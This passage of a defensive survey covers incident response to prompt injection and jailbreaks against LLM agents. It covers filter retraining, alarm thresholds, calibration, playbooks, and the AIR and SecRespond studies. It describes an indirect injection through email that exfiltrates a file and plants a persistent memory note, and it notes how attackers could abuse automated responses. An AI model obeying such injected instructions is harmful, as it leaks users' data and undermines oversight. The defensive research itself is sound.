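| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

The gap for obfuscation is too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain. Agent Security Bench contributes 2,000 templates with essentially no obfuscation, but leaving it out would raise the benchmark figure only to about 9%. The comparison still relies on one competition about one kind of assistant, and it pools attacks against several levels of defence. Most entries also failed, so the shares measure what attackers tried rather than what worked.

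A classifier trained on the benchmarks would have few examples of obfuscated attacks, the class it needed most. If it missed one in five of them, the obfuscation label would be missing from about 1 in 100 benchmark templates but about 14 in 100 competition entries.

Its probabilities would be wrong too. A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what the class looks like, and the two combine by Bayes' rule:

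new odds = old odds × (odds of the class in live traffic / odds of the class in training).

The odds of obfuscation are 0.054/0.946 in the benchmarks and 0.69/0.31 in the competition, which is about 39 times higher. If the classifier gives an email a 10% chance of obfuscation, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 39 to adjust for the competition gives about 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81%. Software that ignored labels below 50% would discard the obfuscation label even though it was probably right.

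A team can make this correction without retraining, but only if it knows the new mix and obfuscated text in live traffic resembles that in the benchmarks. The results on unseen datasets make the second condition doubtful. A team could check both by hand-labelling a random sample of recent attacks every month or so.

### Retraining a filter from a few examples

Once someone has found a new attack, a team can train its filter to recognise it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this quickly instead of trying to build a filter that stops everything. The method starts with a single successful example of a jailbreak strategy. An LLM writes up to 1,000 variations that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests, and the team retrains the filter on these along with harmless prompts.

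The researchers tested six attack strategies on three models of the time, including GPT-4o. Retraining on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of modified versions, such as one using a different cipher from the example, by 93.6%. The researchers also had an LLM write text-matching patterns from the examples. These worked well against the original strategies but noticeably worse against the modified ones, as one would expect of rules that depend on wording.

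The method depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check of the model's outputs will find it afterwards. This is plausible for a jailbreak, which produces harmful text, but less plausible for the email case, where the worker receives an ordinary summary.

A few examples can greatly improve detection of attacks that look innocent. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested a detector on conversations designed to look harmless. The detector was 11.2% accurate with no examples of the attack, but became reliable with fewer than ten examples for each cluster of similar attacks.

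Yang and colleagues connected the two steps, so that flagging a prompt as unfamiliar triggers a filter update. Their filter usually reached its best performance on a new technique after two updates, but encoded prompts and prompts in Zulu took longer. The updates used only attacks that the filter had flagged correctly. In live use, some flagged prompts would be harmless, and updating the filter as if they were attacks would train it to block similar requests.

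*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. For each new jailbreak technique, LLMs generate about 4,000 training examples. Half are harmless requests written in the same style, so that the filter learns that classical Chinese, for instance, is not dangerous in itself. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, whereas the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, staff confirmed 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 of them without further human help. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so an independent test would be useful.

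Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so Sangfor's staff collect them from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. Software looks only for new topics, such as requests for help with gambling. It measures each conversation's average distance from its ten nearest training examples and keeps the conversations whose average is above the 99th percentile. Even if nothing had changed, that would be about 10,000 out of every million conversations. The software therefore groups them and sends a group to a person only when it has at least 30 members, so a single carefully targeted email would not qualify.

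*GuardrailAgent* (2026) consults collections of known attacks instead of retraining. It updates these collections on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, by searching for new datasets and papers. This is cheaper than retraining, but the search usually can't find an attack until it has been published. The search also treats a dataset's popularity as a sign of quality, and an attacker might be able to fake that popularity.

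All these systems restore a filter's ability to block an attack. But a responder who wants a playbook for the attack still needs to assign it a type, and so must decide whether to change the taxonomy.

### When to add a category

Damianakis and Psounis add a class to PIAtlas only if it meets four criteria:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. It can't be described as a technique within an existing class without changing that mechanism.
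3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. A different kind of defence targets it.

A candidate that fails either of the first two tests becomes a technique or sub-technique. For example, a conversation that escalates gradually counts as social engineering spread over several messages. They judge that none of the categories in the other schemes they compared has needed a seventh class. They would merge two classes if models processed both in a single decision, or if all of one class's techniques fit within the other.

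The third criterion keeps one-off attacks out of a public taxonomy, but it's too slow for a company under attack. The company could give the attack a provisional label and replace the label later. The fourth criterion also needs adapting, because PIAtlas is meant to guide defences, not containment. For a response taxonomy, the natural test would be whether the attack needs a response that hasn't been written yet.

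Maintainers may need to split existing types more often than add new ones. In the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues, 60 of the 507 types are catch-alls that each hold at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. An analyst would learn very little from that label, even if a classifier always assigned it correctly.

Constantly revising a taxonomy makes results from different years hard to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the previous release's taxonomy unchanged, with 17 mechanisms at its lowest level, and assigns each attack to exactly one of them. A fixed taxonomy suits a benchmark, whose users want to know whether models have improved. Incident responders have more reason to accept a revision, provided their playbooks still work afterwards.

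### Playbooks and renamed labels

Software that chooses a playbook by looking up a label depends on that label staying the same. If the email assistant's operator adopted a new version of its taxonomy, the failures in the table would follow from how the lookup works.

| Change to the taxonomy | What happens to the lookup |
| --- | --- |
| "Memory poisoning" becomes "persistent context attack" | No playbook matches, so nothing starts or a general default runs |
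| Memory and retrieval poisoning merge | Two playbooks match, and the software may clean the document index while the note stays in memory |
| "Prompt injection" splits into direct and indirect | Neither new label matches the old playbook |
| "Memory poisoning" keeps its name but now includes poisoned documents | The old playbook runs on attacks it wasn't written for, with no error message |

The last change is probably the most dangerous, because the first test of the lookup should reveal the other three. Changes like these also distort statistics. After two types are merged, a monthly report might show a sudden rise in one type of attack even though only the label had changed.

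To prevent this, each stored label should include the taxonomy's name and version. MITRE makes this easy by dating its ATLAS releases, and OWASP by putting the year in its codes, as in LLM01:2026 for prompt injection. OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. A permanent identifier that the publisher never reuses would be a safer basis for a playbook than a rank or a name.

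The operator also needs a table that translates old labels into new ones, and should check every playbook's trigger against it before switching versions. Software can translate labels automatically when types are merged, because every old label has one new equivalent, but not when a type is split. For example, if "prompt injection" is split into direct and indirect, someone has to look up where the text came from to relabel an old incident, and an operator who kept only the label won't have that record.

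## How should automated response act on an uncertain or multiple label?

Automated response should begin with steps that software can undo, because most of the alarms it acts on may be false. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. A detector with 98.3% recall, like the best one Hawkins and colleagues built, would catch 983. If it also flagged 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it would raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 10,973 alarms would be real.

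The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption and may be too low. The same detector wrongly flagged roughly 1.6% of harmless prompts in its own test, and at that rate only about 6% of alarms would be real. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its full set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly because legitimate text such as technical documentation contains instruction-like language. If a detector flagged harmless requests at that rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless request in a thousand.

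False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because a monitor may check every tool output. If a harmless task produces 20 outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the task has an 18% chance of at least one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore also reports the share of tasks with a flagged output for one of its datasets. The paper also measures recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it sets the threshold on the same harmless data it uses for the test. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance.

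### What a 9% alarm justifies

If 9% of alarms are real, an automatic action is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 11 times as much harm in a real attack as it causes each time it runs. Holding an outgoing email until the user confirms it could easily meet that standard. Ending the session might not, since the software would interrupt almost 10,000 harmless sessions a day to stop 983 attacks. Wiping the memory after every alarm would do users much more harm than good.

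Sending every alarm to a person isn't practical either. At five minutes each, the day's alarms would take 914 hours, or about 114 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 934 real alarms and 500 false ones, so 65% are real. The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that harmless prompts with security-related vocabulary can get near-certain injection scores, so another detector that relies on the same vocabulary would probably confirm the false alarm. A check of the logs, such as whether a tool used an address the user never supplied, relies on different evidence.

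### A threshold for restoring memory

The cost figures used earlier to value an attack label also give a threshold for acting on one. Ending a session cost 1, ending it and restoring the memory cost 10, and leaving poisoned memory in place added 50. If *q* is the probability that an attacker has poisoned the memory, only ending the session costs 1 + 50*q* on average. Restoring the memory as well costs 10 whatever the answer, so it is the better choice when

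*q* > (10 − 1) / 50 = 0.18.

In the earlier notation, the threshold is (*r* − *e*) / *h*. It changes with the costs, as the table shows.

| Cost figures | Restore the memory if *q* exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 0.18 |
| Ending and restoring costs only 2 | 0.02 |
| Poisoned memory adds only 5 units of harm | Never, because the formula gives 1.8 |

Automated response should account for less likely labels as well as the most likely one. For example, if an attack has a 70% chance of being an ordinary injection and a 30% chance of having poisoned the memory, the software should restore the memory even though "injection" is the more likely label.

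The probability *q* must also account for false alarms. Suppose a type classifier is 90% sure that the attack, if there was one, poisoned the memory. If the alarm has only a 9% chance of being real, *q* is 0.09 × 0.90, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold. Evidence for the type may also be evidence of an attack. If a new "trusted contact" appears in the memory just after the assistant reads an outsider's email, the software should raise both the probability that the alarm is real and the probability that a real attack poisoned the memory.

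### Calibration

A threshold of 0.18 is useful only if the software's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. A team can test this by investigating past cases with scores near 20% and counting how many were real.

Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 cases a 20% probability of memory poisoning, and so restores the memory in all of them, at a total cost of 10,000. If the scores are calibrated, 200 cases really involve poisoning. Only ending the sessions would have cost 11,000, so restoring was the better choice. If the true share is 5%, only ending the sessions would have cost 3,500, so restoring wasted 6,500.

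A detector can rank inputs well and still have badly calibrated scores. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates ranking prompts by risk from deciding which to block. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a 30% probability of memory poisoning would become 15%, and the software would no longer restore the memory.

Calibration can also fail when a detector moves from a test set to live traffic. If half of the test prompts were attacks, a calibrated score of 90% means the odds that a prompt is an attack are 9 to 1. In a service where one request in a thousand is an attack, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 to 999 for the same score. That is a probability of about 0.9%, so the score overstates the chance of an attack by a factor of about 100.

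Very low scores need caution too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines released detectors that give a real attack a low probability, which other software may treat as strong evidence of safety. A low score from a text detector therefore shouldn't cancel an alarm from another source, such as the tool logs. Near-certain scores also shouldn't be acted on without checking, as the security-related prompts in *PIDS-Bench* show.

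### Several labels, or none

A multi-label classifier gives a separate probability for each type, but the response software has to choose actions, and several types may call for the same one. Suppose the classifier gives a 45% probability that the user typed an injection and a 45% probability that it came from a document. Only one of these can be true in this case, so the probability of an injection by either route is 90%. That may justify suspending outgoing mail, which would contain the attack either way. The case for locking the user's account is weaker, because that helps only if the user typed the attack, which has a 45% probability.

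Adding probabilities in this way works only for types that exclude each other. An attack can be both an indirect injection and a memory poisoning, and adding their probabilities would count such attacks twice. The software should instead estimate the probability that the attack belongs to at least one type that calls for the action.

If the classifier returns "none of the known types", the software can still limit what the system does. Dehghantanha recommends reducing an agent's autonomy when monitoring detects an anomaly. The software pauses tools that change anything, or runs them in simulation, and requires a person's approval to continue. It also restricts outgoing connections and revokes short-lived credentials, while preserving the session for investigators. None of these steps depends on the type of attack. They would stop the email assistant from sending another file but wouldn't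 find the planted note.

### Running several playbooks

An attack with two labels may start two playbooks, and running both without coordination can do damage. For example, one might restore the memory while the other is still copying it as evidence. The software needs rules for ordering the steps and resolving conflicts between them.

Automated response should start with containment that can be reversed, then collect evidence before deleting or restoring anything. CoSAI recommends taking forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the database behind document searches. But if an assistant is sending out files, more could get out while the software makes those copies. CoSAI's own memory playbook suspends access to the poisoned memory before sending analysts a snapshot. Software can reasonably block activity before copying evidence, provided that the block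 doesn't destroy the evidence. Pausing a session is therefore safer than ending it, because ending it may erase the agent's working state.

Simple rules can settle most conflicts:

- If one playbook blocks a component and another would reopen it, the block stays until both have finished.
- If one step would delete something that another needs to examine, the deletion waits.
- The software removes the source of an attack before restoring what the attack corrupted, so that the email can't plant the note again.
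- If both playbooks contain the same step, the software runs it once.

The last rule matters less if clean-up steps are *idempotent*, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Blocking an address is idempotent, but going back one version isn't, because a second run would undo another version. Dehghantanha recommends making emergency stops idempotent.

A person handles steps that can't be reversed, such as permanently deleting a message or telling customers that their data has leaked. Revoking a password or key is harder to classify, because the old one can't be restored but the company can issue a new one.

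### The email case, step by step

Suppose an outgoing file triggers an alarm. The logs show that the assistant read an outsider's message, sent the file to an address the worker never gave, and wrote that address to its memory. After allowing for false alarms, the software gives indirect injection a probability of 90% and memory poisoning 40%. It starts both playbooks but merges their steps.

| Order | Step | Who acts | Can it be undone? |
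| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Suspend the assistant's permission to send mail | Software | Yes |
| 2 | Hide the message from the assistant, but leave it in the mailbox | Software | Yes |
| 3 | Block access to notes written since the message arrived | Software | Yes |
| 4 | Copy the message, the memory and the session's logs | Software | Nothing to undo |
| 5 | Search for other copies of the message and other files sent to that address | Software | Nothing to undo |
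| 6 | Decide whether the note is malicious, and delete it if so | Analyst | Only from the saved copy |
| 7 | Test the assistant and let it send mail again | Analyst | Yes, but not any mail it sends in the meantime |
| 8 | Notify the people whose data was in the file | Company | No |

The worker keeps access to the mailbox throughout. The 40% probability of memory poisoning is well above the threshold of 0.18, so under the cost rule, restoring the memory is better than leaving it alone. But the block in step 3 already stops the assistant from using the note, so the analyst has time to delete one entry instead of restoring everything.

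If the alarm is false, perhaps because the worker had asked the assistant to answer a client's request, the analyst lifts the blocks and nothing is missing, though the worker has lost some time and may be annoyed. If the alarm is real, the file has already been sent and these steps can't recall it.

### AIR: incident response inside an agent

In *AIR* (short for "Agent Incident Response"), Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that automates much of this cycle. Developers write rules that each have a trigger, a check and a remedy. In one example, the trigger is the agent's use of its Python tool. The check, written in ordinary English, is whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

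In AIR, after each tool call, the agent evaluates the rules that apply to that tool, using the latest result, recent events and the current state of its environment. If a check finds an incident, the agent uses its own tools to carry out the rule's remedy and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule, or guardrail, to block similar plans before it carries them out. AIR doesn't need to identify the type of attack because each rule connects a harmful result directly to a remedy, but someone has to anticipate that result.

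Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of GPT-5 agents: one that writes and runs code, one that does household tasks in a simulation, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and judged by hand whether an incident had happened and whether the response had worked. The table shows the totals of the published results for each category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Similar incident prevented |
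| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 567 | 96% | All 122 in the categories where a remedy was possible | 94% |
| Household | 143 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Browser | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

These rates support the claim in the paper's abstract that all three success rates exceed 90%. Several of the rates for remedies and prevention are too low to support the claim of over 95% in the introduction.

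The written remedies seem to help. When the researchers removed them and let the agents work out their own, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The 98% appears to count only incidents that AIR detected. AIR's guardrails also reduced repeat incidents. When the code agent ran the same 100 tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. This shows that the guardrails work on tasks the agent has already seen, which are easier to handle than new ones.

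The biggest limit is that many incidents had no remedy. Xiao and colleagues treated the harm as irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories for the code agent, such as when the agent had deleted sensitive files or posted them online. AIR's checks run after the tool call, so in the email case the file would already have been sent.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but 85 is a small sample. If the actual false-alarm rate were 3.5%, a test of that size would still show no false alarms about one time in twenty, and the service with a million requests a day would get about 35,000 false alarms daily. None of the harmless tasks were for the code agent, and the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 for unrelated reasons. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

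Using AIR against prompt injection is also risky because the agent that checks for the incident is the one the attacker may have just misled. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and they suggest, but didn't test, sending low-confidence cases to a person or another checker. A separate model with no access to the attacker's text might be safer, though it would have less information about what happened.

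AIR also automates some remedies that a person would handle under this section's approach. Its sample rule for a phishing email has the agent delete the message from the inbox, which could destroy the evidence an analyst needs to find other victims.

### SecRespond: finding all the damage

The AIR tests involved fairly short tasks. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models investigate a larger intrusion. They attacked 10 rented cloud computers and saved a copy of each disk. Many of the attacks installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Because the computers were ordinary hosts, not AI systems, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find a planted note in an assistant's memory.

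Each of 23 models received the disk copy and a security product's reports. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions had set off alerts, so the models had to search for the rest. They then wrote reports on the attack and a plan for repairing the host, but didn't carry out the plan. Three language models scored the reports against 280 checkpoints, and their scores closely matched a human expert's on a sample.

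No model achieved complete detection and remediation on any host, and every model was better at finding problems than at planning how to fix them. The best overall, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, averaged over nine hosts because it refused to work on the tenth. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection but only 36.0% for planning.

The plans were more often incomplete than wrong. A model might correctly recommend stopping a malicious program and deleting its file, but omit replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the host's normal services still worked. The models also had more trouble finding *persistence mechanisms*, the changes that let an attacker survive a restart or clean-up, as the planted note does in the email assistant example. On average, they detected 58.8% of these mechanisms, compared with 75.4% of malicious programs and files.

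Written procedures helped in most cases. Wang and colleagues gave some models general instructions based on the work of a professional response team, which didn't include the answers for any host. GPT-5.4's planning score on one host rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score on another fell by 12 points, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had completed the listed steps. This is some evidence that playbooks are worth using, but that completing one doesn't prove a system is clean.

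Newer models may do better, since scores in most model families rose from one version to the next. There were exceptions, such as Kimi K2.6, which scored lower for planning than K2.5.

### When the attacker wants the response

Attackers can exploit an automatic response, since anyone who can set off an alarm may also be able to set off the action that follows. If the software suspends every account that receives a suspicious message, an outsider could lock out a worker by sending one. If it restores the memory to an earlier state after every alarm, an attacker could keep erasing a user's recent notes. An attacker could also set off many alarms with little effort, keeping analysts busy while a real attack goes unnoticed.

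Rules that software writes after an incident can also block legitimate activity. AIR's phishing example ends with a guardrail against opening email from similar senders. If the attacker had imitated a real supplier, a broadly worded guardrail might block the supplier's email too.

The tools that investigate an attack have to read the attacker's text. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools used for forensic analysis, and recommends isolating those tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can't affect other systems. An investigating model should also have no permission to delete records or reopen a blocked tool. Otherwise, an injection in the original email could also compromise the response.

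The software could limit the damage by acting on the message or its source instead of the person who received it, and by requiring evidence that an outsider can't easily fake before it does anything disruptive. It can also cap the number of accounts it suspends in an hour and ask a person to approve more. The drawback is that a real attack on many accounts would also reach the cap. These measures are inferred from how the responses work, and neither AIR nor SecRespond tests an attacker who is trying to provoke a response.

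### Automation or human approval?

The main argument for automation is speed. AIR took an average of 7 to 12 seconds to check for an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to respond, whereas a person may take minutes just to open the alert. During a leak, waiting can do irreversible harm, because nobody can recall a file once an outsider has read it. People also can't carefully review 11,000 alarms a day. If they try, they may start approving everything, which adds delay but little judgement.

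The argument for human approval is that software can repeat a wrong decision for thousands of users before anyone notices, and the false-alarm figures suggest that it would often be wrong. An analyst can call the worker to ask whether the file was supposed to go out, and may learn in a minute what no classifier can infer from the text. Human review can also catch an incomplete repair, but SecRespond didn't compare the models with human responders, so it doesn't show that people would miss less.

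Dehghantanha recommends human approval for sensitive actions such as payments, external emails and destructive operations, and accepts that this slows the agent down. Reviewers should see the proposed action and the retrieved text that led to it. The company has to employ enough reviewers to keep up. CoSAI also calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery.

We can use the loss figures to decide when it's worth asking a person. Suppose a person can determine for certain whether an attacker poisoned the memory, the time and delay add a loss of 2, and a temporary block prevents further harm in the meantime. Asking and then responding correctly has an average loss of 2 + 1 + 9*q*. Comparing that with the two automatic choices gives three ranges of *q*.

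| Probability of memory poisoning | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | End the session and leave the memory alone |
| 5% to 78% | Ask a person |
| Above 78% | Restore the memory automatically |

If 9% of alarms are real and one attack in ten poisons memory, the starting probability of memory poisoning is 0.9%, so most alarms would never reach a person. The email case would, because its probability is 40%. In that case, asking a person has an average loss of 6.6, compared with 10 for restoring automatically and 21 for only ending the session.

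The middle range shrinks as a person's time gets more expensive, and disappears if asking costs more than 7.38, because the person's answer provides only the attack's type, and knowing that is worth at most 7.38 with these figures. The range also shrinks if reviewers make mistakes or if harm continues while they decide. The upper limit of 78% is based only on average cost, so a company might still want approval for a restoration that would permanently erase users' notes.

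Dividing the work by step looks better than automating every step or requiring human approval for all of them. Software can block quickly when the block is easy to reverse, and a person can decide about deletion once the situation is stable. The hard cases are those where even a temporary block does serious harm, such as stopping an assistant that handles a hospital's urgent messages. In these cases, the operator needs a manual substitute in place before an attack, because neither fast software nor a careful analyst can make the pause safe.

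A company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. For the email assistant, the safest default is to keep the blocks in place, delete nothing, and call someone else. The worker could still read and send mail by hand until morning.
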